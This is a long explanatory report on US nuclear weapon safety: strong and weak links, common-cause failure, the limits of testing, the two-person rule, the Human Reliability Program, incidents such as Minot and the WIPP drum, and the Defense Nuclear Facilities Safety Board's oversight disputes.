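The limits for normal and abnormal environments apply until the weapon receives the signals that operate its safety devices. Both numbers date from Walske's 1968 letter. NNSA, which wrote the order, presents all three limits as its positions for negotiating each weapon's requirements with the Defense Department. A weapon that entered service under an older standard does not automatically have to meet them.

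The order requires features that reduce plutonium dispersal in an accident, but it sets no comparable numerical limit on how much dispersal is acceptable.

Wolfgang shows how a designer can meet the two limits from Walske's letter. Under normal conditions, three switches block energy, and each has at most one chance in 1,000 of letting it through when it should not. Multiplying these probabilities gives at most one chance in a billion that all three let energy through. For an accident, the designer assumes that the ordinary safety switch fails, so the two remaining switches, both strong links, give at most one chance in a million.

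For work on nuclear explosives, such as assembly, transport or dismantling, the department relies on its rule of two independent positive measures rather than a numerical standard. It prefers that one act as early in the chain of events as practical and the other as late as possible. If lightning struck a building where technicians were working on a warhead, a metal structure that carries the current to the ground would act early, and a strong link inside the warhead would act late.

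The department prefers removing the hazard to relying on the metal structure, but it prefers the structure to an instruction to stop work when a storm approaches. It treats two measures as the minimum and asks for more where practical.

### When two safeguards fail together

These calculations depend heavily on the measures failing independently. Two measures that each fail once in 1,000 demands fail together once in a million only if the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the other fails.

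Now suppose that a tenth of each measure's failures come from a shared cause that defeats both at once, such as a faulty batch of material or a blow that crushes both switches. The shared cause alone strikes once in 10,000 demands. The remaining failures are still independent and coincide less than once in a million demands, which adds almost nothing:

1/10,000 + (9/10,000 × 9/10,000) ≈ 1/10,000

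The pair is now about 100 times more likely to fail than we would calculate by multiplying the two failure probabilities, although each measure is as good as before. A third measure would not help if the same cause defeated it too.

More reliable parts allow a small fraction of failures to have a shared cause. According to Mueller and colleagues, Sandia's goal for each safety subsystem was a failure probability below one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. When each fails once in 10,000 demands, the pair meets the one-in-a-million limit only if no more than about 1% of the failures have a shared cause.

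Designers therefore try to give the two strong links different types of mechanism and different signal patterns, because with identical patterns one stray connection could operate both. Ideally, each strong link would also have its own weak link and its own way of passing on energy. Plummer and Greenwood admit that designers did not always achieve this, partly because the weapon had too little space. *Dependence effects in unique signal transmission* (1988), another Sandia study, notes that analyses frequently neglect dependence, even though it can make an accidental unique signal more likely.

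### Why testing cannot prove the limit

Testing alone is an impractical way to show that a weapon design meets the safety limits. If a weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of detonating in an accident, the chance of seeing no detonation in *n* trials is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* reaches about 3 million. Engineers would therefore need about 3 million realistic accidents without a detonation to claim, with 95% confidence, that the design met the limit. For the limit of one in a billion, they would need about 3 billion weapon lifetimes without a detonation.

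Wolfgang makes the same point with a smaller number, estimating that verifying a one-in-a-million system would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the plants would make for the weapons themselves. Even that may be too few, because 100,000 trials without a failure would support the one-in-a-million limit with only about 10% confidence.

Splitting the system in two makes testing more manageable, since about 3,000 successful trials can support a claim of one failure in 1,000. But separate tests of two strong links cannot measure how often a single accident would defeat both. Engineers would have to test the links together to measure that directly, which would again take 3 million trials. The claim that the links are independent therefore has to rest mainly on physical reasoning about how each one works and what could damage both.

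Donnell also objects on practical grounds that the tests destroy expensive hardware and that suitable facilities do not exist for some of the conditions. Real accidents also combine fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity in more ways than anyone could reproduce. He concludes that designers have to build safety in, because they cannot add it by testing.

Engineers still need tests in this approach, but they use them to answer narrower questions. By testing a reasonable number of parts, they can check that a capacitor melts at the expected temperature or that a strong link locks after a wrong event. They then combine these results with the design argument to get a safety figure for the whole weapon, which is reliable only if that argument is sound.

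### Where the design can still fail

Wolfgang argues that weapons built on these principles may also be safe in accidents that nobody imagined. There is good reason to believe this, because a capacitor that melts in a fuel fire will melt in any fire that is hot enough, whatever started it. But first-generation strong links had gaps that engineers recognised only when they thought of new accidents.

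Plummer and Greenwood describe three weaknesses in older designs. The capacitor was not always close to the strong links, so a local hot spot could destroy a strong link while the capacitor still worked. A high enough voltage could jump across the electrical contacts even when they were open. The cables to the detonators ran outside the protected firing unit, so in some accidents energy might reach them without passing through the strong links. The later magnetic strong links addressed the high voltage, and the movable explosive pellet addressed the exposed cables, but these improvements were for new weapons, and the older designs stayed in service.

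Strong links cannot stop a blow that sets off the explosive at several points at once, because the energy does not come through the firing circuit. One-point safety does not cover this case either. In 2011 Donnell wrote that no design requirements existed for multipoint initiation in accidents, although designers had to evaluate the danger. The 2026 order lists "multipoint safety" among the improvements for researchers to pursue.

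Ageing is a separate problem because weapons can remain in service for 30 years or more. Donnell noted in 2011 that many safety components in the stockpile were first-generation devices from the 1970s. Some changes with age only make a weapon less reliable, as when a strong link jams shut. Others could make it less safe, for instance if insulation deteriorates and opens a new path around the barrier. Ageing can also be a shared cause of failure in both of a weapon's strong links, since they have usually spent the same years in the same conditions.

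The Department of Energy requires regular examination and testing of stockpile weapons, including their safety components. These checks can catch common defects but are much less likely to catch rare ones. Inspectors would need to examine about 300 weapons from a large stockpile to have a 95% chance of finding a defect that affects one weapon in 100, a rate still far above one in a million.

Plummer and Greenwood describe a further check, an independent safety group at Sandia whose funding and management are separate from the designers'. Its evaluation lists where a design departs from the safety principles but does not declare the weapon acceptable. Donnell writes that every design falls short in some respects of the perfection implied by "assured safety". The department concedes that nobody can guarantee that an unintended detonation will never happen, and it aims in its operations to make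 one as unlikely as is reasonably practical.

The strong links also respond to the correct signals no matter who sends them. If an insider can send those signals, protection depends on use control and on the other people around the weapon.

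## The two-person rule and the Human Reliability Program

The weapons programme controls the people around a weapon in two main ways. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon. The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program screens people in sensitive nuclear jobs every year, to check that both people with a weapon are fit to be there.

### Where the two-person rule came from

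With sealed weapons, a saboteur no longer had to get hold of a separate capsule. A year after the first sealed weapons entered the stockpile, Fred Iklé, an analyst at RAND, a think tank that worked for the Air Force, proposed locks on the weapons themselves and wider use of sensors that would block firing unless they detected an authorised use (*On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, 1958). The Isegoria blog post *Nuclear Explosion* reproduces a later recollection, apparently Iklé's own, of also recommending that two people always be in charge of critical controls. According to this account, a single airman sometimes had access to a weapon before then and could have set it off alone.

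Iklé was one of several people working on the problem, and it is hard to say how much influence his memo had. The reference entry *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* dates the "two-man rule" to the late 1950s and says it was meant to stop a single deranged officer or unauthorised civilian. Coded locks, called permissive action links, followed in 1962.

### What the rule requires

In a missile silo, the equipment enforces the two-person rule. *Two-man rule*, from The President and the Bomb, explains that a launch takes two keys, set too far apart for one person to turn both within the short time allowed. Maintenance and assembly have no second key, so people must follow the rule as a procedure. The Department of Defense requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. Each must have a security clearance, hold current certification in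 a reliability programme, and know the task well enough to detect an incorrect or unauthorised act.

Two people can easily satisfy the head count and still fail the last condition. A guard standing beside an electrician would notice a hammer but probably not a cable plugged into the wrong socket. A second technician filling in forms with her back turned knows the task but can't see it being done.

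Under the two-person rule, someone who wants to sabotage a weapon has to recruit, deceive or overpower the other person. A colleague may also catch a technician's honest mistake. But the second person's presence only gives them a chance to notice an act and does not physically stop it, so the rule works better against an act that takes several steps than against a single quick one.

The two-person rule offers little protection against two people who collude. Managers can rotate the pairs to make collusion harder to arrange, but people then work with colleagues whose habits they know less well. Deference is probably a more common problem. A new technician who sees a twenty-year veteran skip a step may assume the veteran has a reason.

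The two-person rule fails when both people share a misunderstanding, just as two strong links can fail together from a shared cause. If both technicians are reading the same misprinted procedure, the second will approve the first one's wrong connection.

### Which jobs the Human Reliability Program covers

The programme rests on a federal regulation, 10 CFR Part 712, first issued in January 2004. The eCFR's *Human Reliability Program*, the government's online text of it as of 10 July 2026, lists four kinds of job that require certification:

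- jobs with access to "Category I" nuclear material, meaning the quantities of plutonium or enriched uranium that need the strongest protection, or with responsibility for moving or guarding it;
- work on nuclear explosives or selected components, including guarding and transporting them;
- jobs with access to information about weaknesses in the protection of such shipments;
- any other job that could significantly affect national security or cause "unacceptable damage", if a senior official approves the designation.

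"Unacceptable damage" includes a nuclear detonation, a theft of material, or an interruption of nuclear explosive operations with a significant impact on national security. Because interruptions count, the "always" half of the always/never requirement applies to staff as well as to hardware.

Before managers nominate a job under the fourth heading, they must consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make screening unnecessary. If so, they must adopt those controls where practicable. Limiting workers' access to the material reduces the need to monitor them, and the same preference for removing hazards appears throughout the department's surety order.

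### The yearly review

A candidate needs a Q clearance, the department's highest, and must sign releases that let the programme collect and share personal information. Anyone who has used a hallucinogen in the past five years is ineligible. Certification lasts at most 12 months, and each renewal has four parts: a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation that includes drug and alcohol tests, and a security review. Some designated jobs also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph. Officials must resolve any doubt against the individual.

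**The supervisor's review** draws on what the supervisor personally knows. The regulation lists signs of trouble, including arrests, deceit, recurring financial irresponsibility, moodiness, repeated absence and the appearance of unusual stress. The list ends with a catch-all, "any unusual conduct". Workers must also report such signs in certified colleagues and in themselves. A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must immediately stop that person's sensitive work, bar them, even under escort, from the areas that hold the material, and notify management within 24 hours.

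**The medical assessment** is based on the person's actual job, and the doctor may not proceed without a job description. Poor colour vision, for example, might disqualify someone who connects coloured wires but not someone who guards a gate. A psychologist interviews each person every year and gives a standard psychological test at entry and every three years after that. Anyone who has been on sick leave for five consecutive days must see the programme's medical staff in person before returning to normal duties.

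The Human Reliability Program tests workers for drugs and alcohol at random at least once every 12 months, and also after incidents or on reasonable suspicion. A worker has two hours to appear, and a late arrival counts as a refusal. A worker who refuses a drug test is immediately removed from sensitive duties. The alcohol limit is 0.02%, a quarter of the usual American driving limit. Anyone at or above it is sent home and may not perform sensitive duties for 24 hours. People who work on nuclear explosives may not drink in the eight hours before a scheduled shift.

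**The security review** is separate from the clearance, so officials may clear someone after investigating a concern and still refuse certification on the same facts. The review is less strict than the other parts of the cycle because the certifying official may renew a certification if the security staff have not finished within 12 months, as long as the clearance is still valid.

The armed forces run a similar programme, the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program. According to the Department of Defense, it also begins with a background investigation, a medical screening, a check of the personnel file and professional qualifications, and an interview, followed by periodic evaluation.

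### Removal and appeal

A temporary removal is a precaution and does not mean that anyone has judged the worker unfit. In the eCFR text, removal alone is not a reason to cut pay or benefits, and the worker must receive written notice within five business days. Management can then reinstate the worker, require treatment or another step first, or send the case to the senior federal manager at the site, who alone can revoke the certification. A temporary removal has no overall time limit.

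After a revocation, the worker has 20 working days to ask the same manager to reconsider or to request a hearing before an administrative judge in another office of the department. At the hearing, the worker may call and cross-examine witnesses and bring a lawyer at their own expense. The worker must show that the decision was clearly erroneous or that extraordinary circumstances justify recertification, and the judge may not consider evidence that the worker has reformed since the manager's decision. Any remaining doubt again counts against the worker. Either side can then ask an Under Secretary to review the case on the existing record.

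A worker who loses certification for refusing to cooperate gets no hearing, only a request for reconsideration by the manager who made the decision.

### Changes up to 2026

The rules on certification and appeal date mostly from the April 2018 amendments in the Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2018). The latest amendments in the July 2026 text are technical ones from June 2023, when the Department of Energy (2023) updated several regulations to match changes in its organisation.

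In May 2026 the Department of Energy tried to give the programme an expiry date. Under its rule, *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), Part 712 would have lapsed on 13 July 2031 unless the Secretary extended it. Most of the other regulations in the rule, including the one that protects contractor employees who report wrongdoing, would have had only one year. The department gave Part 712 five years because it helps protect staff, facilities, materials and information.

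The Department of Energy withdrew the rule on 9 July, four days before it was due to take effect, after receiving adverse comments, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's note *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). But the department had published an identical proposal on the same day as the rule, and that proposal was still pending in July.

### Why screening rarely finds a spy

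*The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, the National Research Council's 2003 report for the Energy Department on polygraph screening, gives an example in which 10 of 10,000 employees are spies. It assumes the test scores 0.90 on an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is generous, because most of the research had tested polygraphs on specific incidents, and the committee thought screening was almost certainly less accurate. An examiner can set the threshold to catch most of the spies or to clear most of the innocent employees.

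| Result | Threshold that catches most spies | Threshold that spares most innocent staff |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent staff who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent staff who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

With the first threshold, only about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy, and the laboratory casts suspicion on 16% of its honest staff. With the second, about one in 20 of those who fail is a spy, but eight of the ten spies keep their jobs and have a passed test on file. The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for employee screening.

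The trouble arises mainly because spies are rare, so it affects any test for a rare kind of person, including a psychological test. It is much less severe for common conditions. If 500 of the 10,000 employees had a drinking problem and a test for it performed as well as the polygraph does at the first threshold, the test would flag 400 of them along with about 1,520 others. Roughly one in five of those flagged would have the problem, which is enough to justify a conversation with a doctor.

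Most of Part 712 deals with common problems of this sort, such as drink, debt, illness and stress, and the case for screening for them is fairly good. Screening is a weak way to find a disciplined traitor who has none of these problems. Resolving doubts against the individual amounts to choosing the first threshold, so some reliable people will be wrongly flagged.

### What the record shows

Removal figures are scarce. Part 712 requires each site's medical director to send the department an annual summary of medical activity, but it doesn't require anyone to publish how many people a site removes. For the older military programme, Herbert Abrams, a physician at Stanford, reported in 1986 that the armed forces had permanently removed about 5,000 people in a typical year since the mid-1970s, between 4% and 5% of those certified. These figures show that commanders used the programme, but they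 can't show how many of the people removed would have done harm, or how many dangerous people stayed.

The best-known failure involved screened people working in teams. On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bound for Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where the missiles were to be retired. All 12 should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried real ones. Crews at several stages skipped the required checks, and the officer who inspected the missiles before take-off looked only at the six with dummies. The bomber stood overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require, flew south the next morning and sat at Barksdale for hours before a ground crew there noticed the real warheads. For about 36 hours, nobody had known they were missing from storage.

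A second person was available at almost every step but did not help, because everyone shared the mistaken belief. Once the missiles had left storage, the crews thought they were handling dummies and saw no reason to follow the rules for nuclear weapons. The Air Force later relieved several commanders and decertified about 65 people. A Defense Science Board task force blamed a long decline in attention to the nuclear mission. Annual medical exams would not have detected that decline.

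Guards failed to stop the intrusion at Y-12, a weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences and reached the outer wall of the building where the plant stores its highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans on the wall, splashed it with blood and hit it with hammers. The Energy Department's inspector general found that a camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. Officers inside heard the hammering and mistook it for maintenance work.

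Part 712 covers people who guard such material, so certification should have been routine for these officers. They had grown used to false alarms and broken equipment, but nobody suggested that they were disloyal or drunk. A programme that examines people one at a time is poorly suited to finding a bad habit that a whole shift shares.

Both cases count against the idea that two certified people are enough. They provide less evidence about the lone insider, whom the measures were mainly meant to stop. There is no known case of one person setting off an American weapon, which is encouraging, but coded locks, strong links and guards have been in place over the same decades, and nobody can separate their effects from those of the measures.

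### Privacy, stigma and avoiding the doctor

People in the programme give up a good deal of privacy. They must tell its medical staff immediately about any physical or mental condition that needs medication or treatment, and their colleagues must report on them. The regulation allows the psychologist to give results only to the programme's physician and the site's medical director, and requires the psychological record to be locked away separately from the rest of the medical file. But management still receives a recommendation, and colleagues will notice when someone stops going into the secure area.

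The more serious objection is that the programme may make weapons work less safe. A technician who is becoming depressed knows that seeing a doctor triggers a duty to report, and that she may lose the work she trained for as a result. If she stays away from the doctor, the programme has left an untreated person beside a nuclear weapon. The wording of the regulation makes this worse, since it lists "depression" and "suicidal tendencies" alongside deceit and criminal conduct.

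The programme is intended partly to get people treated. The stated purposes of its medical standards include early diagnosis, accommodation and rehabilitation. Workers can refer themselves for evaluation, and the doctor may recommend restricted duties instead of removal. Someone who completes an approved course of treatment for alcohol or drug abuse can return, with unannounced tests for the next three years.

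These protections cover the early stages better than the late ones. The removal cannot "in itself" reduce a worker's pay, but there is no such guarantee for promotion or for what happens after a revocation. If she recovers after the manager has revoked her certification, she cannot use the recovery as evidence at her hearing. She therefore has a strong reason to seek treatment early, provided she trusts the people she must report it to.

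## Outside oversight of the weapons sites, 1988–2024

The Energy Department runs the two-person rule and the Human Reliability Program itself. Until 1988 it also judged the safety of its own weapons sites, with little outside inspection. That year Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), a small federal agency that inspects the sites and advises the Secretary of Energy but cannot give orders.

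The Safety Board deals mainly with the safety of nuclear facilities, such as plutonium workshops, waste stores and warhead assembly buildings. Congress excluded the safety of the weapons themselves from the Board's work. Its findings are therefore evidence of how the sites handle dangerous material, but offer little evidence of whether a warhead's strong link would hold in a fire.

### Why Congress wanted an outside inspector

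The secrecy that protected bomb designs also hid pollution. In December 1949, operators at Hanford, the plutonium production site in Washington State, deliberately released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine in an experiment. People downwind learned of it only in 1986, when the Department of Energy released about 19,000 pages of old records. A large fire in 1969 at Rocky Flats, the plutonium pit factory near Denver, led independent scientists to test the soil outside the fence, where they found plutonium.

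The Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, argues in *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) that the government shielded weapons work from outside scrutiny so that it could produce as many weapons as possible. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives a similar account in *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). The GAO adds that the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 led lawmakers to doubt that the Department of Energy could police itself.

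A Senate report from the time warned of "complacency" about safety in weapons work, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organisation. The FBI raided Rocky Flats the year after Congress created the Board, and the contractor that ran the site later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes.

### What the Board can and cannot do

Under the *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (DNFSB, 2023), the President appoints the Board's five members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent. Members must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same party. None may work for the department or its contractors, or have a significant financial relationship with them. Three members make a quorum. If the Board loses its quorum, the chair can keep using most of the Board's powers for up to a year, but needs another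 member's agreement to issue a recommendation or open an investigation.

The Board can subpoena witnesses and documents, and a court can punish anyone who refuses. It can also require the Secretary to report on a safety problem by a set date. The department must give it "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information the Board considers necessary.

The Board may station inspectors at any defense nuclear facility. It keeps them at five of the ten sites it oversees: Hanford, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Savannah River and Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads. The inspectors watch daily operations and write weekly reports, which the Board publishes. Livermore and Sandia have no resident inspectors, so Board engineers report on them monthly.

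The Board cannot fine a contractor or close a building, and the law bars its reviews from delaying construction. Its main tool is the formal recommendation, which the Secretary must answer in writing but may reject. If the Secretary rejects one, the Board can reaffirm or revise it. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasons and send them to Congress.

Even after accepting a recommendation, the Secretary can report to the President and Congress that carrying it out is impracticable because it would cost too much or interfere with stockpile requirements. If the Board finds an imminent or severe threat, the President decides whether to accept its recommendation.

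### One recommendation, from 2009 to 2017

On 26 October 2009 the Board sent the Secretary a recommendation about earthquakes at the Los Alamos plutonium facility. The Board calculated that an earthquake could cause a radioactive release more than 100 times the department's public health guideline, according to the law-firm blog Troutman Energy Report. The guideline is 25 rem for a person at the site boundary, so the calculated dose was above 2,500 rem. Most of that dose would build up over decades from inhaled plutonium.

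The dates below come from DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Plutonium Facility Seismic Safety* and the department's own record.

| Step | Time allowed by law | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary's response | 45 days after publication, plus up to 45 more | Accepted on 2 February 2010, after 88 days |
| Plan for carrying it out | 90 days after the final decision is published, plus up to 45 more | Sent on 13 July 2010, after 134 days |
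| Completion | One year, or a report to Congress explaining the delay | Board closed the recommendation on 3 January 2017, nearly six and a half years after the plan |

The department met the extended deadlines for paperwork a day or two early, but the physical work and analysis took far longer. In January 2013 the Board gave the department 60 days to report how well it was protecting workers and the public from an earthquake while that work continued.

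In its closing letter, DNFSB credited the department with many upgrades but wrote that "significant questions remain" about whether the building was suitable for long-term use. NNSA had still not finished a second earthquake analysis it had first promised in 2012. The Board can therefore close a recommendation, and stop pursuing a problem in that form, when the problem is only partly solved.

### The halt at Los Alamos

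The plutonium facility stopped most of its work during those years because of a different danger, a criticality accident. Too much plutonium too close together can start a chain reaction. The burst of radiation can kill people nearby, although it would not be a nuclear explosion. Even a worker's hands add to the risk, because they reflect neutrons back into the metal. Workshops therefore set strict limits on how much plutonium may sit in one place.

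In August 2011, technicians at Los Alamos broke those limits by placing eight plutonium rods side by side for a photograph. Many of the laboratory's criticality specialists left around that time. In October 2012 an NNSA official warned a colleague by email of a "Train Wreck Coming" at the laboratory, and another email that month described its managers as "still in denial". On 27 June 2013 the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, paused the work. Los Alamos restarted it in stages, and some of it had still not resumed nearly four years later.

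McMillan stopped work at the only facility in the country that could make and fully test plutonium pits, which is evidence that safety could override the schedule. But he did so almost two years after the photograph and eight months after the emails. A 2014 internal NNSA report, which the Center for Public Integrity obtained, blamed NNSA for leaving the contractor to manage the problem with "minimal Federal intervention". NNSA called this policy "Eyes On, Hands Off".

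The Board's staff had also documented repeated safety problems at Los Alamos before the halt. It is hard to tell how much their warnings contributed to McMillan's decision, because people inside NNSA were warning about safety too.

### The drum that burst

On 14 February 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst underground at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in the salt beds of south-eastern New Mexico. The drum contained nitrate salts left over from plutonium processing. Nitrates supply oxygen to a fire, so packers needed to soak up the liquid with a mineral absorbent that would not burn. They used a wheat-based cat litter instead, which provided fuel. The mixture slowly heated itself until the drum failed, about ten weeks after workers packed it.

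The written procedure mistakenly called for an "organic" absorbent, although the laboratory's technical advice was to use an inorganic one. A second person checking each drum against that procedure would have approved it. Hundreds of other drums contained similar mixtures.

Los Alamos was also working to a deadline. After a wildfire came close to the drums, the lab had agreed with the state to remove a large quantity of waste by the end of June 2014. The deadline was meant to improve safety, which makes this case harder to read as the lab putting production ahead of caution, but it still put pressure on the people packing the waste.

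The release exposed 22 workers to low levels of contamination, and a small amount of radioactive material escaped into the air outside. The repository took no waste for nearly three years. The department's investigators concluded that the accident was preventable. The Board had inspectors at Los Alamos but did not prevent it. About two inspectors at a site that size can look for weak waste management, but they cannot check what goes into every drum.

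### The case for less oversight

Laboratory managers have long complained that the Board takes up too much of their time. A 2012 National Academy of Sciences report questioned why the laboratories had to devote so much effort to the Board's inspections. In 2017 the laboratories' directors argued that the department had let the Board become the de facto regulator of all the department's operations, including work unrelated to weapons.

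In June 2017 Sean Sullivan, the Board's chairman, went further and privately urged the White House to abolish the Board or shrink it. He called it a Cold War "relic" that duplicated the department's inspections and had imposed "myriad unnecessary" costs. He wrote that closing it would save about $31 million a year but gave no specific examples of the unnecessary costs.

The three Democrats on the Board disagreed. Jessie Roberson, a former assistant secretary of energy, wrote that the department's operational problems showed a continuing need for independent oversight. Three days before his letter to the White House, Sullivan himself had written to NNSA about a uranium building under construction in Tennessee. The Board's staff had found that fire pumps there could fail in an earthquake.

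Eugene Aloise, a GAO director, had answered the broader complaint at a 2012 House hearing. He blamed the weapons laboratories' cost overruns and technical failures on "ineffective oversight" by the department and on laboratories that did not put safety and security first in daily work.

Nobody seems to have added up what the Board's advice costs or what accidents it prevents, so neither side can settle the matter with a figure. The Board's budget is small compared with the cost of a serious accident. The department's recovery plan for the waste repository alone came to more than $240 million, which is more than the Board spends in seven years. This comparison supports the Board only if its work prevents such accidents, and it did not prevent the one at the repository.

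The directors' complaint about work unrelated to weapons is more specific. According to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020), a commission on the laboratories found in 2015 that staff sometimes mistook the Board's observations for formal recommendations and followed them. The commission suspected that the department was overreacting to the issues the Board raised. If so, the department could have stopped applying rules for plutonium buildings to ordinary laboratories without restricting the Board.

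Outside reviewers found in 2018 that a bitter division among the Board's members had damaged the agency's work and staff morale. Sullivan stepped down that February (Center for Public Integrity, 2018).

### The 2018 access order

In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which replaced a 2001 manual on how its staff should deal with the Board. The department had some good reasons to revise the manual and had been trying to update it since 2006. The manual let the Board accept or reject the department's plans, a power the statute did not give it. Officials also argued that the department had blurred the line between its own responsibility for safety and the Board's advisory role. A 2017 deregulation campaign, which aimed to cut costs and make the laboratories more efficient, finally prompted the revision.

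The Board asked for the draft in December 2017 and received it the following April, 18 days before the department issued the order. It objected to four changes:

- The order exempted facilities in the lower hazard categories, where the department expected an accident to have only local effects.
- It defined "public health and safety" as the safety of people beyond the site boundary, which left out the workers.
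- It dropped the words that let the Board decide what access it needed.
- It allowed officials to withhold draft documents and keep the Board's staff out of internal deliberations.

The Board's staff estimated that the order could limit oversight to 29% of the department's defense nuclear facilities. According to DNFSB (2018), the Board would have had no role under the order at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, where a waste drum had burst in 2014.

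Anne White, an assistant secretary of energy, told a Board hearing that the order applied only to the department's own staff. Energy Secretary Rick Perry wrote to the Board that the order did not take away any of its legal authority. This was formally true because the Board could still issue subpoenas, but its new chairman, Bruce Hamilton, told Congress that having to use them would slow its work.

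The clearest practical effect was at Pantex. Before technicians work on a warhead there, a study group examines whether the safeguards for the operation are good enough. The Board's staff had observed these discussions since the 1990s. In 2018 NNSA excluded the staff, arguing that the group needed to speak freely, and offered to brief them afterwards. NNSA's concern was reasonable, because engineers may voice fewer doubts in front of an outside inspector. But a briefing could easily leave out doubts the group had raised and then dismissed, and the Board refused to accept briefings as a substitute.

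Congress sided with the Board in a defense law of December 2019, which confirmed that the Board's mission includes worker safety and that it has access to deliberations and to facilities in every hazard category. The law also changed the wording on access from "ready" to "prompt and unfettered". GAO later found that several parts of the department's order had also conflicted with the old statute. The department disputed this but replaced the order in June 2020, and NNSA let the Board's staff back into the Pantex discussions on a trial basis.

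One case from the dispute suggests that some of the delay managers blamed on the Board came from how the department dealt with it. In 2019 the Board recommended changes to safety controls at Pantex. Under the old manual, officials would have consulted the Board's staff while writing their plan. This time they wrote it alone, the Board judged it inadequate, and the department had to write another. An NNSA official at Pantex told GAO that earlier consultation would have reduced the rework.

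The Board and the department later signed an agreement on access. In fiscal year 2024 the Board sent the department 20 letters with technical reports on safety problems. In one, it questioned the design of a new plutonium plant at Savannah River. The design relied on workers noticing a spill or fire and leaving before they received any radiation.

The Board issued only one formal recommendation in 2024, in January, about moving radioactive material around Los Alamos. GAO reports that the laboratory had not analysed some credible accidents, such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff. The recommendation was still the Board's most recent in August 2025, by which time the Board had lost its quorum.

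## New missions after the Cold War, from weapons simulation to AI, 1989–2024

In the late 1980s, more than 115,000 people were developing and producing nuclear weapons for the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service. By 1993 the country had stopped testing the weapons and designing new ones. Managers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia needed another reason for the country to keep three weapons laboratories. They offered several over the next thirty years, most recently AI.

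### What the laboratories kept and what they lost

The laboratories still had enough money at first. *Nuclear Weapons Laboratories*, a 1993 Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, reported that their operating budgets rose 58% after inflation between 1979 and 1992, compared with 15% at the department's energy laboratories. Part of that growth paid for cleaning up contaminated land, taking apart retired weapons and keeping the remaining ones safe and secure. The budgets barely dropped in 1993, when weapons activities accounted for between 50% and 61% of each laboratory's operating budget. Work for the Defense Department raised the military share to between 67% and 78%.

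Staff numbers fell slightly, then grew well past their Cold War level. The 1994 figures below come from the American Institute of Physics' *Galvin Panel Suggests Rescuing Labs from DOE Mismanagement and Excesses* (1995), and later figures come from the Congressional Research Service.

| Laboratory | Budget, fiscal year 1994 | Staff, fiscal year 1994 | Permanent staff, fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
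| Los Alamos | $1.07 billion | 7,024 | 12,800 |
| Lawrence Livermore | $965 million | 7,321 | 8,600 |
| Sandia | $1.30 billion | 8,494 | 14,200 |

The two counts may define staff differently. The early figure probably leaves out, for example, the roughly 3,000 contract workers on site at Los Alamos in 1993. Even so, the three laboratories clearly grew, while the whole weapons complex shrank to about 62,500 people by 2023. Most of the jobs lost were at the production plants.

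The laboratories lost nuclear testing after the last of the country's 1,054 tests in September 1992. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied Livermore's weapons scientists through fieldwork, argued in *Nuclear Rites* (1996) that tests were also rites of passage. In his account, young physicists gained authority by taking a design to detonation and seeing it perform as predicted. If he was right, the end of testing threatened both the laboratories' supply of data and their way of producing experts.

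The end of nuclear testing also limited what engineers could do for surety. The 1992 law that imposed the first moratorium allowed up to 15 more tests, mainly to check new safety features, but President Clinton never used them. Sandia could still develop better strong links, because engineers can test these switches without a nuclear explosion. But replacing a warhead's main explosive with one that is harder to set off in a fire alters the nuclear package itself, and designers were reluctant to do that without a test.

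### Stewardship and the search for other work

The department replaced nuclear testing with science-based stockpile stewardship. Each year technicians take some weapons from the stockpile and dismantle them to look for cracks, corrosion and other changes. If they find a defect, designers study its effects, partly through hydrodynamic tests. In these tests, they detonate the explosive around a metal that stands in for plutonium and photograph the implosion with X-rays. They then calculate whether the complete weapon would still work, using computer codes they have checked against records of past nuclear tests. The three laboratory directors report every year on whether they need a new nuclear test to settle any doubt.

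The most expensive new facility was the National Ignition Facility at Livermore, which cost far more than the planned $1.1 billion. It focuses 192 laser beams on a small capsule of hydrogen fuel to briefly create conditions like those inside an exploding weapon. A Secretary of Energy Advisory Board panel led by Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, supported the facility in *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (1995) but called it a risk, because it might not imitate a warhead's secondary well enough or attract the scientists that stewardship needed. In December 2022 the facility first released more fusion energy than the laser had delivered to the target, about ten years after Livermore's own deadline.

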